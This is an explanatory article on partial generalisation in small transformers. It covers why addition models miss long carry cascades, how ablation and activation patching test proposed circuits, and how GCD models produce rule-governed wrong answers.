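# Partial generalisation in neural networks: correct arithmetic circuits that fail on some cases

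## What it means for a network to learn a rule and still fail

Partial generalisation is when a neural network answers correctly on some kinds of input that were not in its training data, but fails systematically on other kinds that the same rule covers. Arithmetic is the easiest place to study it. Engineers train a network to add by running it on many worked sums and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match. They do not write in the rules of addition, so the network ends up with a procedure that fits the examples but may not be addition.

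Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a small network to add pairs of five-digit numbers. It handled 45 + 55 = 100 well but did badly on 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give one of its wrong answers. For 555 + 446, the network writes 0901 instead of 1001. The two right-hand digits are correct, but the network doesn't carry the 1 into the hundreds column, so that digit stays at 9 and no carry reaches the thousands. Yet when they trained a one-layer model of this kind again, it answered almost 99% of a million test questions correctly, getting 12,621 wrong.

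### How a transformer writes an answer

The network is a transformer, the type used in nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can each contain one or more digits. In these small addition models, every digit is its own token. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers containing two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each position up to the current one and combining their information according to those weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. In an addition model, a head can fetch the two digits of a column, and an MLP layer can help turn them into an answer digit.

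*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component adds its output to a running vector rather than overwriting it. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove or swap one while leaving the others in place.

The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It adds one token to the text, then runs again to produce the next. The output appears from left to right, so a number normally starts with its largest place.

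### The carry rule

The column sum is the sum of the two digits in one column, before any incoming carry. The column total is that sum plus the incoming carry, and its last digit is the one to write down. Whether the column sends a carry to its left-hand neighbour depends on the column sum:

| Column sum | Sends a carry? | Share of random digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | Never | 45% |
| 9 | Only if it receives one | 10% |
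| 10 or more | Always | 45% |

A column's own digits determine whether it produces a carry, unless they sum to 9. In that case, the column produces a carry only if it receives one. A carry that passes through one or more such columns is called a carry cascade.

Cascades cause no special trouble on paper, because a person starts at the units and has each carry before needing it. A transformer that writes the leading digit first works in the opposite order. In five-digit addition, the leading digit of the six-digit answer is the carry out of the leftmost column. This carry depends on the first column from the left whose digits do not sum to 9. The leading digit is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more, and 0 if it sums to 8 or less or if every column sums to 9. For 99999 + 00001, the deciding column is the units, so the leading digit depends on all five columns. The model has to determine it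 in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, before it has written any answer digits to use as intermediate results.

The leading digit depends on the units column in only one of every 10,000 random five-digit questions, so a model could get all of those questions wrong and still score 99.99%.

Researchers often get round this problem with reverse addition, a format that puts the units first. Large language models can also get round it by writing out their working before answering. The model that wrote 0901 had neither option.

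### How researchers test a circuit

To find out how a network computes something, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of the network's components that carries out that computation. Plausible explanations of a circuit are easy to invent, so researchers need experiments that could prove them wrong.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value, usually zero or the component's average over many inputs, to see how much worse the model performs. Quirke and Barez ablated each of their model's three attention heads on sums that need no carry. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct digit (lower is better). Ablating the first or second head raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Ablating the third raised it to 3.7, which is higher than the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability (about 2.3). This is good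 evidence that the third head does the basic column addition.

Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output with its average may introduce a value that the component never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of points on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that some networks contain backup heads, which take over part of the work when an ablation disables the usual head. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked much less important than it was.

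Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the output that the same component gave on a different input. For example, a researcher might run a model that adds correctly on 445 + 555 and on 445 + 554. The questions differ in one digit, but only the first has a carry out of the units column, and the answers are 1000 and 0999. The researcher then copies one component's output from the first run into the second. If the leading digit changes from 0 to 1, that output was enough to deliver the carry. Copying in the other direction tests whether the output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can give different results, and that patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt the researcher used. This is a serious restriction for studying partial generalisation, because a researcher can see a circuit pass every test on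 ordinary sums and still learn nothing about cascades.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal state, such as whether a given column receives a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may ignore it. A powerful enough probe may also learn to compute the quantity rather than read it from the state. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

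### Telling partial generalisation from other failures

A wrong sum alone does not show partial generalisation, because the model may have memorised its training answers, may make random errors, or may have been given numbers longer than any it trained on.

Memorisation is the easiest of these to rule out. A model that has only stored answers has none stored for a new question, so the test is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs kept out of training. There are 10 billion possible five-digit questions and Quirke and Barez trained on 1.8 million, so a random test question is almost certainly new. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a control experiment that replaced the correct answers with random ones, which left memorisation as the only way to fit the training set. The model needed 1,000 passes through the data to reach 87.8% on that set, far more than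 it needed for real arithmetic, and its held-out accuracy did not rise. Memorisation can also be a temporary stage, as in grokking, where a model generalises long after it has fitted its training set.

High held-out accuracy does not rule out partial generalisation. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, shows this with a baseline that is not a neural network. The baseline collects single-column steps from a training set of two-digit sums (two digits and an incoming carry give an answer digit and an outgoing carry) and uses only those steps to answer new questions. It scored 100% when the held-out questions were a random 20% of all sums, but zero when they were the sums with sustained carries. A random hold-out has the same mix of cases as the training set, so it is a poor way to find failures in a rare class.

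Random slips, in which the model has the right procedure but executes it unreliably, are harder to separate out. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that large language models make such slips when small errors in attention accumulate over a long task until the model outputs a wrong token. The paper's formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task and does not treat columns that sum to 9 differently from other columns.

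An obvious test is to ask a model the same question several times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this into a score, the share of a model's error that varies between repeated samples. The score is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent. It is easy to misread. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a model that answers every question correctly 8 times out of 9 gets the maximum of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 gets only 0.125. Repeated sampling has a more basic problem with small addition models, because a network that always writes its most probable digit will repeat any error it makes, whatever the cause.

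So a more useful test is whether the errors cluster in a class that someone can name before looking at them. The class has to be named first because any handful of errors will share some feature if one looks for long enough. For addition, the class might be "questions in which a carry passes through two or more columns". A tester can then compare the error rate on a thousand of those questions with the rate on a thousand others of the same length. Errors can cluster very strongly. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports that a single pattern accounted for about 90% of the errors made by models trained on the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one.

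Errors can cluster in one type of case without repeating predictably. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats some carry errors as independent random events. At each position of a type the paper calls a close carry, the language model errs with probability *p*, so it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This fits some models well and others less well. Where it fits, we know that these errors occur at close carries but can't predict which ones, so the model has an identifiable weakness but does not follow a fixed wrong rule.

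Failure on longer inputs is a separate problem, and changing the length while keeping the arithmetic the same isolates it. Shintani trained a tiny transformer on two-digit addition, and it got 92% of answers exactly right. Writing the same sums in a three-digit layout, such as 049 + 007 for 49 + 07, reduced this to 0.08%, although the carries were unchanged. The length at which a model fails also depends on what else it has trained on. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on reverse addition struggled beyond their training length, while models also trained on longer related tasks coped with longer sums. These length effects do not explain 0901, because numbers like 555 and 446 are well within a five-digit model's training length.

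Some researchers would reject the idea that a network can learn a rule and still fail. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that 95% accuracy on a task with exact answers does not show that a model has "basically learned it". A child who understands addition does not occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2, so on this view a model that makes such errors has not understood addition at all.

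The objection is right that the model has not learned addition as a whole, but errors like 0901 follow a pattern. Adding each column correctly, but passing on a carry only when the column's own two digits reach 10, gives exactly this answer. The model must do more than that, since this procedure would also fail on 45 + 55, which Quirke and Barez found their model could do. Still, a procedure of this general kind works on billions of unseen questions and fails on cases that can be described, so calling it "no addition" leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

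### Why arithmetic, and what the evidence must show

For most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed circuit may look plausible without being real. In arithmetic, as Quirke and colleagues note, researchers can compute the correct output for any input and know which cases are difficult. They can create hard cases, for instance by changing one of the two numbers so that chosen columns sum to 9. They can also examine a failure digit by digit, as with 0901. But knowing one correct method does not reveal which method a network uses, because the network may have learned another that works just as well.

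Explaining partial generalisation requires identifying which cases fail and what in the network makes them fail. Error counts alone cannot establish the cause because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways.

Quirke and Barez report that their analysis predicted the failure on long carries, and that experiment then confirmed it. Addition made the failure easier to predict, because it is clear from the rules, before anyone trains a model, that columns that sum to 9 are the awkward case. Most tasks people give neural networks don't come with a list of awkward cases.

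## Small transformers trained on addition and the long carries they miss

Quirke and Barez analysed their one-layer model and concluded that it calculates most answer digits from three neighbouring columns. That is enough for about 99% of sums, because few carries travel further. In 445 + 555, the carry must pass from the units to the thousands, and the model fails to carry it that far.

### How the one-layer model adds

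Quirke and Barez number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Column 3 is therefore the thousands column, and A3 is the thousands digit of the answer. The model computes A3 in a single step, at the token just before A3 appears. Each of its three attention heads deals with one column:

- The third head adds the two digits of column 3, ignoring any carry, and keeps the last digit of the sum. This has ten possible results.
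- The second head tests whether column 2 sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9 (three results).
- The first head tests whether column 1 sums to 10 or more (two results).

The MLP layer combines these. There are 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations, each with one correct answer digit. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised all 60, like a lookup table. They argue that it is large enough to store that many entries without mixing them up, but they did not prove this experimentally.

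Their pseudocode amounts to a short rule. If s<sub>k</sub> is the column sum of column *k*, then

A<sub>k</sub> = the last digit of s<sub>k</sub> + c,

where c = 1 if s<sub>k−1</sub> is 10 or more, or if s<sub>k−1</sub> is 9 and s<sub>k−2</sub> is 10 or more. Otherwise c = 0.

The last two digits of the answer need less computation than this because there are fewer columns to their right. The first two, A5 and A4, seem to get more. The model uses all three heads at the "=" token, though the rule would not require it to, and Quirke and Barez did not work out what the extra computation does.

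The evidence for this account comes from attention patterns and ablation. As the model writes its answer, each head's attention moves one column to the right per digit, and the three heads stay one column apart. Quirke and Barez ablated all the heads at one token at a time and recorded which answer digits went wrong. When they did this at the token where the model should be computing A4, for example, the model got only A4 wrong on 97 questions, and the next most common error pattern appeared 7 times. So the model seems to handle each digit separately.

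Quirke and Barez also ablated the model's state at the tokens before "=". Its answers did not get worse, and they concluded that the model does no calculation until it has the whole question. This finding is less informative than it appears, because the heads in a one-layer model read the original tokens, not anything computed at those tokens, so anything the model works out early can never reach a later position. The model could test for carries earlier, as Quirke and Barez say is feasible, but it could not use the results.

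### Why 45 + 55 works and 445 + 555 fails

The table shows the three-column rule applied to the two sums and to 555 + 446. Its last column shows a simpler rule, in which a digit position produces a carry only when its own two digits add up to at least 10.

| Question | Column sums, left to right | Correct answer | Three-column rule | Direct carries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 55 | 9, 10 | 0100 | 0100 | 0000 |
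| 445 + 555 | 9, 9, 10 | 1000 | 0000 | 0900 |
| 555 + 446 | 9, 9, 11 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |

In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on the tens column, which sums to 9, and the units column, which sums to 10. The rule uses both columns and gets the carry right. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on the units column, three places away, but the rule uses only the hundreds and tens columns. Both sum to 9, so neither produces a carry by itself, and the rule misses the leading 1.

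Quirke and Barez found that the loss was low when a carry passed through one 9, but high and erratic when it had to pass through more. They then trained a second one-layer model with a different random seed, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and an answer format that begins with a plus sign. This model had the same weakness, so the failure was not specific to one training run.

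Some of the reported training losses don't fit the rule, though. The tens digit, A1, needs only the carry from the units column, so the rule always predicts it correctly. But A1 has the highest final training loss of the six digits, at 0.046, against 0.003 for A3 and less than 0.001 for A5. The rule explains why long carries should fail, but something else evidently raises the loss on the tens digit.

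### How often the rule should fail

The overall error rate provides another check. The calculation below is not from either Quirke paper, and it assumes that every digit is random.

The rule fails exactly when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. This requires one column to sum to 10 or more (probability 0.45) and the next two to its left to both sum to 9 (probability 0.1 each), so the probability for a given starting column is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. In a five-digit question, the carry can start in the units, tens or hundreds column. No two of these cases can occur in the same question, because one column would have to sum both to 9 and to 10 or more. The rule therefore fails on 3 × 0.45% = 1.35% of five-digit questions.

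A model that lost the carry after a single 9 would do far worse. That pattern can occur at four positions, with a probability of 4.5% at each. Subtracting the 0.6% of questions that contain it twice gives a failure rate of 17.4%.

The retrained one-layer model got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%. This is much closer to the three-column rule's 1.35% than to 17.4%, which is good evidence that the model can carry past one 9. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the rule exactly. On a million random questions, the rule would make about 13,500 errors, and chance would rarely change that by more than two or three hundred. So if the test questions were random, the model must have answered some of the long cascades correctly. The total doesn't show which questions the model got wrong, but counting errors separately for each cascade length would show where they occur.

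As the table shows, using only direct carries gives 0901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. A model that worked this way would lose a carry at the first pair of digits that sums to 9, and would get about 17.4% of questions wrong.

The 0901 example probably illustrates the simpler rule and isn't a typical answer from the trained model. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) is an earlier version of the paper with that example. It uses a similar sum, 144 + 56, to show what would happen to a model that used only direct carries, though it misprints the correct answer as 210 instead of 200. In the same passage, Quirke, Neo and Barez state that the one-layer model could carry across two digits but not three or more, which agrees with the calculation above.

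That version sorts questions by how many digits a carry has to cascade through, and lists about 11% of five-digit questions at four digits and 2% at five. But these are the chances that exactly four columns, or all five, sum to 10 or more without an incoming carry, in which case nothing has to cascade. A carry that starts in the units and passes through four 9s occurs in only 0.0045% of questions, so testing a model on long carries takes far more random questions than the listed percentages suggest.

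Much larger models have a similar limit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, find that pretrained language models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead, and fail when a carry depends on digits beyond that.

### The repair

The three-column rule effectively treats a 9 as "no carry" when it reaches the last column it can use. But the right answer at that point is "it depends". Quirke and colleagues trained models that keep this third possibility open until they can settle it. They describe the method with three terms:

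- ST (sum type) labels a column by its own digits as a definite carry, no carry or, if they sum to 9, a possible carry.
- TriAdd combines a column's ST with the result for the column to its right, which settles any possible carry.
- SV (sum validation) is the outcome of TriAdd: a settled yes or no.

Here is the method on 445 + 555, starting from the units:

| Column | Column sum | ST | SV | Incoming carry | Answer digit |
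|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | Definite carry | Carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Possible carry | Carry | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | Possible carry | Carry | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | No carry | No carry | 1 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 0 | No carry | No carry | 0 | 0 |

The units column sends a carry to the tens, which sends one to the hundreds, which sends one to the thousands, so both possible carries happen and the answer is 1000. In 444 + 555, the units column also sums to 9. Nothing can carry into the units, so none of the three possible carries happens and the answer is 0999.

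A transformer can't work through this table from the top, because it reads and writes the largest digits first. The two-layer model instead starts before it has read the whole question. In the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in detail, the network classifies column 2 when it reads the second number's hundreds digit, and column 1 when it reads the tens digit. At the units digit it classifies column 0 and combines the result with column 1. At "=" it handles columns 3 and 4, combines all the results and produces the leading digit. The second layer makes this possible because its heads can read results that the first layer left at earlier tokens.

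Quirke and colleagues reached this account on their third attempt. They first supposed that the two-layer model did the same calculation as the one-layer model, only more thoroughly, but it had too few useful components before the first answer digit to do this. They then supposed that it stored the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18, and had every answer digit ready by the time it reached "=", but the model was still adding the columns one at a time as it wrote the answer.

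Quirke and colleagues tested the third account with activation patching. In one test, they replaced the output of the head that should classify column 1 with its output from a different question, and found that the head supplied a carry used in A5, A4 and A3, as the account predicts. Other parts of the account are less certain. One component's output could represent either two states or three, and they found that a slightly altered version of their pseudocode would work with two.

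The patching also showed that the repaired model still contains something like the old rule. To write the hundreds digit, the model calculates the direct carry again from the tens digits, even though it has already worked out the settled carry for that column. It uses the settled carry only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the direct carry early in training, when it was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later. If so, training kept the partial rule and added a second calculation that overrides it when needed.

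### How well the repaired models work

Quirke and colleagues trained 15 two-layer models to add numbers of 5 to 15 digits. None of the models for up to 13 digits made more than three errors in a million questions. The 14-digit model made 199 and the 15-digit model made 10. All 15 models contained components for the same subtasks, although they used different attention heads for them.

The current version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* covers 46 models trained on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 make fewer than 10 errors per million, and the paper describes one circuit skeleton that they share. In a test of whether the mapped components are enough by themselves, they kept 94% of the accuracy, while random sets of components kept 0%.

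This comparison rules out the possibility that almost any part of the network would have worked, but it is weaker evidence about long carries. The missing 0.06 is more than four times the share of questions that the one-layer model got wrong, so a circuit could score 0.94 and still fail on every long cascade. The researchers also found the shared skeleton by defining the subtasks in advance and then searching each model for matching components, a method that can easily miss anything else the models do.

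The models did less well on subtraction, which has a similar problem with borrowing. A column with two equal digits borrows only if the column to its right borrows from it. The model also has to write the sign first, so it must determine which number is larger before it produces any digits. A two-layer model trained only on six-digit subtraction made no errors in a million questions, but one trained on ten-digit subtraction made 6,672, while a ten-digit addition model of the same size made none.

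Models trained on both addition and subtraction were usually less accurate at subtraction, sometimes by a lot. A ten-digit model with three layers made 2 errors per million in addition and 295 per million in subtraction. Some of these models began estimating the answer's sign at the first token of the question. If the first number begins with an 8 or 9, the answer is more likely to be positive, and the models used this cue even though it is sometimes wrong.

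Starting training from the weights of a trained addition model helped in several cases. A ten-digit model made this way got 6 additions and 7 subtractions wrong per million. In the example that Quirke and colleagues analysed, most of the copied components ended up serving both operations. But an 11-digit model that started with good addition weights finished with 11,066 addition errors per million, almost as many as the original one-layer model. So a network can lose a correct circuit when it is trained on something else.

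### Whether depth or data made the difference

The two-layer models had an extra layer and trained on data with many more long cascades than random questions contain, but the data alone doesn't explain their improvement over the one-layer model. Quirke and Barez state in an appendix that they had already increased the number of cascades in the one-layer model's training data to speed up training. That model still failed on long carries, despite training on plenty of them.

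Quirke and colleagues also list what they tried before adding a layer. Adding even more cascades to the training data made a model learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Giving a single layer four or five heads didn't help either. Replacing the "=" with the word "equals" gave the model more steps between the question and the answer. As expected, this didn't help, because a one-layer model can't use anything it computes during those extra steps. Two layers with two heads each were not enough, and the smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each.

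According to another appendix to the same paper, adding rare cases to the training data did lower the loss. Both statements could be true if extra cascades help only a network that already has enough layers and heads to handle them. Quirke and colleagues do not report results for a two-layer model trained on ordinary random questions, the comparison that would show whether the enriched data was necessary.

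In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained six one-layer and six two-layer small transformers on the same 30% of all three-digit sums that come to less than 1,000, without adding extra examples of cascading carries. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but none of the one-layer models did.

These sums are too small to include a long cascade, because a carry can pass through two 9s only if the answer is at least 1,000. But Kruthoff also trained a two-layer model on four-digit sums, and it too reached perfect accuracy. By a simple count, only about 0.4% of those sums send a carry through two 9s, but the training set would still have included around 60,000 of them. So two layers can learn the correct method from ordinary data, at least for cascades of this length.

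Unlike the Quirke models, Kruthoff's main models read the whole question at once and fill in all the answer digits together, so they do not have to write the leading digit first. He also found the same overall method in models that write one token at a time.

Kruthoff's analysis also shows what the second layer contributes. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, with sums of 9 in a separate group. In the second layer, one attention head helps to decide which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the 1. When Kruthoff ablated that head, the models still added a 1 wherever it was needed, but often added one to other columns too. When he ablated the final MLP, most columns without an incoming carry were still correct, but most that needed one came out exactly 1 too low. In the one-layer models, he found no point at which the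 network had sorted the questions by whether a column needed a carry.

Depth is therefore the better explanation, although a one-layer model could in principle do the task. A single head could give each column ten times the weight of the column to its right, which would deliver the whole sum as one number. The MLP would then have to detect whether that number had reached 100,000, which means telling 99,999 from 100,000. None of the one-layer models in these studies appears to have learned anything so precise.

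Even with enough layers, training may not find the right method. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote addition layers directly into the weights of two small language models from the Qwen2.5 family. The layers mark which columns create a carry and which would pass one on, much as ST does, and bring the result to each answer digit. In all ten sessions, the modified models answered all 100 questions correctly at every length tested, including lengths of 13 to 30 digits, which the agent had never been able to test.

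For comparison, the researchers trained the larger model on the same practice material with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. The trained model became less accurate as the numbers grew. They note that LoRA is not the best training method for this purpose, which puts training at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Still, the comparison shows that a transformer can implement a correct procedure for long addition that ordinary fine-tuning does not produce.

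The networks in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) are finite-state machines, which work one step at a time and take as many steps as a calculation requires. They can therefore avoid the depth limit of a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers for each token it generates. Several networks trained on numbers of at most three digits could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest in the test. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s took about 50 million steps. However, success varied with the training schedule, and longer training did not always help.

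### When the training data allows a wrong rule

The training data for the Quirke models included the cases they got wrong. Shintani studied a small transformer that failed on cases outside its training data. He trained it on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which together contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and so every single-column step needed for addition of any length. The model still got almost all real three-digit sums wrong.

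Part of the failure was due to the three-digit layout, in which 49 + 7 is written as 049 + 007. Adding the same two-digit sums to the training data in this layout raised accuracy on sums written this way from 0.08% to 44%, but lowered accuracy on the original layout from 92% to 59%. Accuracy on real three-digit sums stayed at zero in the simplest test, where nothing carries into the hundreds.

When the training data contains only sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. A model can therefore learn to output this carry as the hundreds digit without learning to add a hundreds column. On 241 + 320, such a model would put 0 in the hundreds place instead of 5.

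Shintani measured how strongly the model preferred the flag digit to the correct one. The preference was large, and it stayed large when he added more examples of the kind the model already had. Adding the same number of examples chosen to contradict the flag reversed the preference. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with both top digits correct rose from almost zero to 69%.

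Very few of those answers were entirely correct. When the top two digits were correct, the bottom two were also correct only about 5% of the time. Shintani found that the model had to learn the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. He took a model whose carry problem he had already reduced and trained it on examples that taught both together, which brought accuracy on the three types of three-digit sum to between 54% and 70%. The same amount of data on the lower digits alone brought it only to between 40% and 51%. Data on the upper digits alone did no better than extra examples of the kind the model already had, with accuracy between 31% and 42%.

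He then moved to a larger, two-layer model, in which nearly all the remaining errors of this sort affected only the tens digit. The digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Training on examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66% to 82%.

The network was extremely small and got 8% of its own training sums wrong before any of the repairs. Shintani inferred the carry flag from the model's outputs and attention, and did not trace a full circuit. The later repairs worked by supplying examples from beyond the original two-digit data, so they do not show that a model can extend two-digit addition by itself.

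Even so, treating the hundreds digit as a carry flag is a different kind of failure from losing a cascade of carries. The one-layer Quirke model's training data included sums that its rule got wrong, and a deeper network could learn from them. The carry-flag rule gives the right answer to every two-digit sum, so neither more two-digit examples nor more layers could reveal the error.

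## Small models whose wrong answers follow exact rules

Shintani inferred the carry flag largely from his model's answers. Other researchers have taken this approach further, and for some small models they can predict almost every wrong answer without looking inside the network.

The method works when researchers know the mathematics of the task well. They group the possible questions by some property, such as the greatest common divisor of a pair of numbers, and give the model many questions from each group. If the answers within a group follow a pattern, the researchers propose a rule that would produce it and check the rule on new questions. Wrong answers make the best test because two different faulty methods will usually give different ones. Researchers can't use right answers to distinguish between correct methods, since all of them give the same answer.

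### A list of divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of random pairs of numbers up to a million. Each model read and wrote numbers in one base. Base 10 uses the digits 0 to 9, base 2 uses 0 and 1, and base 30 uses 30 different digits, each with its own token. The training program kept generating new pairs from a trillion possibilities, so a test pair was very unlikely to have appeared in training.

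Three rules describe the answers of the base-10 model:

1. Pairs with the same GCD get the same answer (about 99.9% of the time).
2. The model has a list of GCDs that it gets right. Up to 100, these are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
3. If the true GCD is not on the list, the model answers with the largest number on the list that divides it.

| True GCD | 7 | 14 | 15 | 30 | 32 | 36 |
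|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

For 45 and 60, which have a GCD of 15, the rules therefore give 5.

Every number on the list is a product of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so a number's final digits show whether it is divisible by such a product. The last digit is enough to test for 2 and 5. A number is divisible by 25 if its last two digits are 00, 25, 50 or 75, and testing for 16 requires the last four. But multiples of 3 and 7 can end in any digits, so the ending can't be used to test for them. Charton concludes that the model compares the endings of both numbers and outputs the largest number on the list that divides both.

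Other bases support this explanation. In base 2, a model only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. The numbers 8 and 12 become 1000 and 1100, which share two final zeros, and the model correctly answers 4. But 7 and 14 become 111 and 1110, which share no final zeros, so the model answers 1 instead of 7. In base 30, the final digits also show whether a number is a multiple of 3, and the model gets 27 of the first 100 GCDs right. In base 31, which is prime, it gets only the GCDs 1 and 31 right.

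To follow these rules, the model only needs to determine which numbers on its list divide both inputs. It answers 1 for pairs with a GCD of 3 and for pairs with a GCD of 7, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Charton takes the first rule to mean that the model can detect whether two pairs have the same GCD, which is more than the rules require.

Increasing the network's size barely changed its accuracy. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3% accuracy, and a model with 24 encoder layers, 24 decoder layers and 714 million weights reached 93.4%. A second layer fixed the errors on long carries in the addition task, but extra layers did not enable the model to test for divisibility by 3 or 7 in this one.

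### High accuracy from a few cases

The base-10 model scored 84.7% on random pairs, although it correctly predicted only 13 of the first 100 GCDs. Charton measured the first figure on a natural test set of random pairs and the second on a stratified test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100.

The two results are compatible because most random pairs have a small GCD. The probability that two large random numbers have a GCD of *k* is about 6/(π²*k*²), which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and only 0.006% for 100. Adding these probabilities for the 13 GCDs on the list gives

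(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/64 + 1/100 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 84.3%.

The measured 84.7% is slightly higher, which is unsurprising because it is the best of six runs. The 13 GCDs account for essentially all of the model's accuracy.

Charton's paper does not include this sum and gives a theoretical accuracy of 88.6% for base 10. The formula in its appendix combines the contributions of the two primes incorrectly. The error is larger in base 15, where the appendix gives 80.3%, the direct calculation gives 71.2%, and the model scored 71.7%. The corrected figures therefore support the three rules better than the published ones do.

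A model could score 61% by answering 1 every time. The models for bases 211 and 997 answered 1 for every GCD up to 100, and scored 61.3%. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the software manual for these experiments, includes a log from another short run. After about six minutes of training, the model answered 8,323 of 10,000 test questions correctly. Those correct answers covered only eight GCDs, and 5,948 of them were for pairs whose GCD was 1.

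Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, call ordinary accuracy "overly optimistic" for this task and instead count the GCDs that a model gets right. After about a billion training examples, models trained only on new pairs got 27 GCDs right on average, while models trained on the same 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62 right.

Counting correct GCDs can mislead in the other direction, because a GCD of 97 counts as much as a GCD of 1. In one of Charton's experiments, a change in the training data raised the base-2 model's count of correct GCDs from 7 to 17 but reduced its accuracy on random pairs from 81.6% to 16.5%. The new data contained too few pairs with a GCD of 1, and the model never learned to give that answer.

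### How the list grows

A model learns its list in jumps. The base-30 model at first had 17 GCDs on its list. After about 50 epochs of 300,000 examples each, it learned 25, along with 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8, along with 24, 40 and 72, at around epoch 220, and 27, along with 54, at around epoch 660. Each time it learned a new power of a prime, it also learned its products with numbers already on the list.

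In large bases, a model can eventually learn small primes that do not divide the base. A base-1000 model correctly predicted 13 GCD values after 84 epochs, and its training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% by epoch 193. By epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 GCD values, including 3, 6, 12 and 15. Charton compares this to grokking, although these models had no fixed training set to fit first. The three rules still held with 3 on the list, so the model now answered 15 correctly but gave 3 for a GCD of 33.

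Changing the training data helped much more. When Charton drew numbers uniformly up to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the training data almost never included an easy pair like 6 and 9. He then used a log-uniform distribution, which produces as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. The base-10 model went from 13 correct GCDs to 48, and its accuracy on random pairs rose to 97.6%. The best model, which used base 2401, got 73 GCDs right.

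Even this model's wrong answers, which covered 27 GCDs, fitted the old rule. It answered 1 when the correct GCD was any of the sixteen primes from 29 to 97, 7 when it was 49, 14 when it was 98 and 27 when it was 81. The rule failed only for short periods in training, when a model was learning a new divisor and sometimes gave the old answer and sometimes the new one.

When the distribution of GCDs was made log-uniform as well, the best models got 91 out of 100 GCDs right. In base 10, the number of correct GCDs rose from 48 to 65, while accuracy on random pairs fell from 97.6% to 94.3%.

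Charton also gave every GCD from 1 to 100 equal weight in training, and the answers became much harder to explain. The base-10 model still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for a whole group kept changing. At epoch 266, it answered 1 for pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on. At epoch 267 it answered either 11 or 19 for the same pairs, and at epoch 268 it answered 73. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, although the number of GCD values it got right hardly changed.

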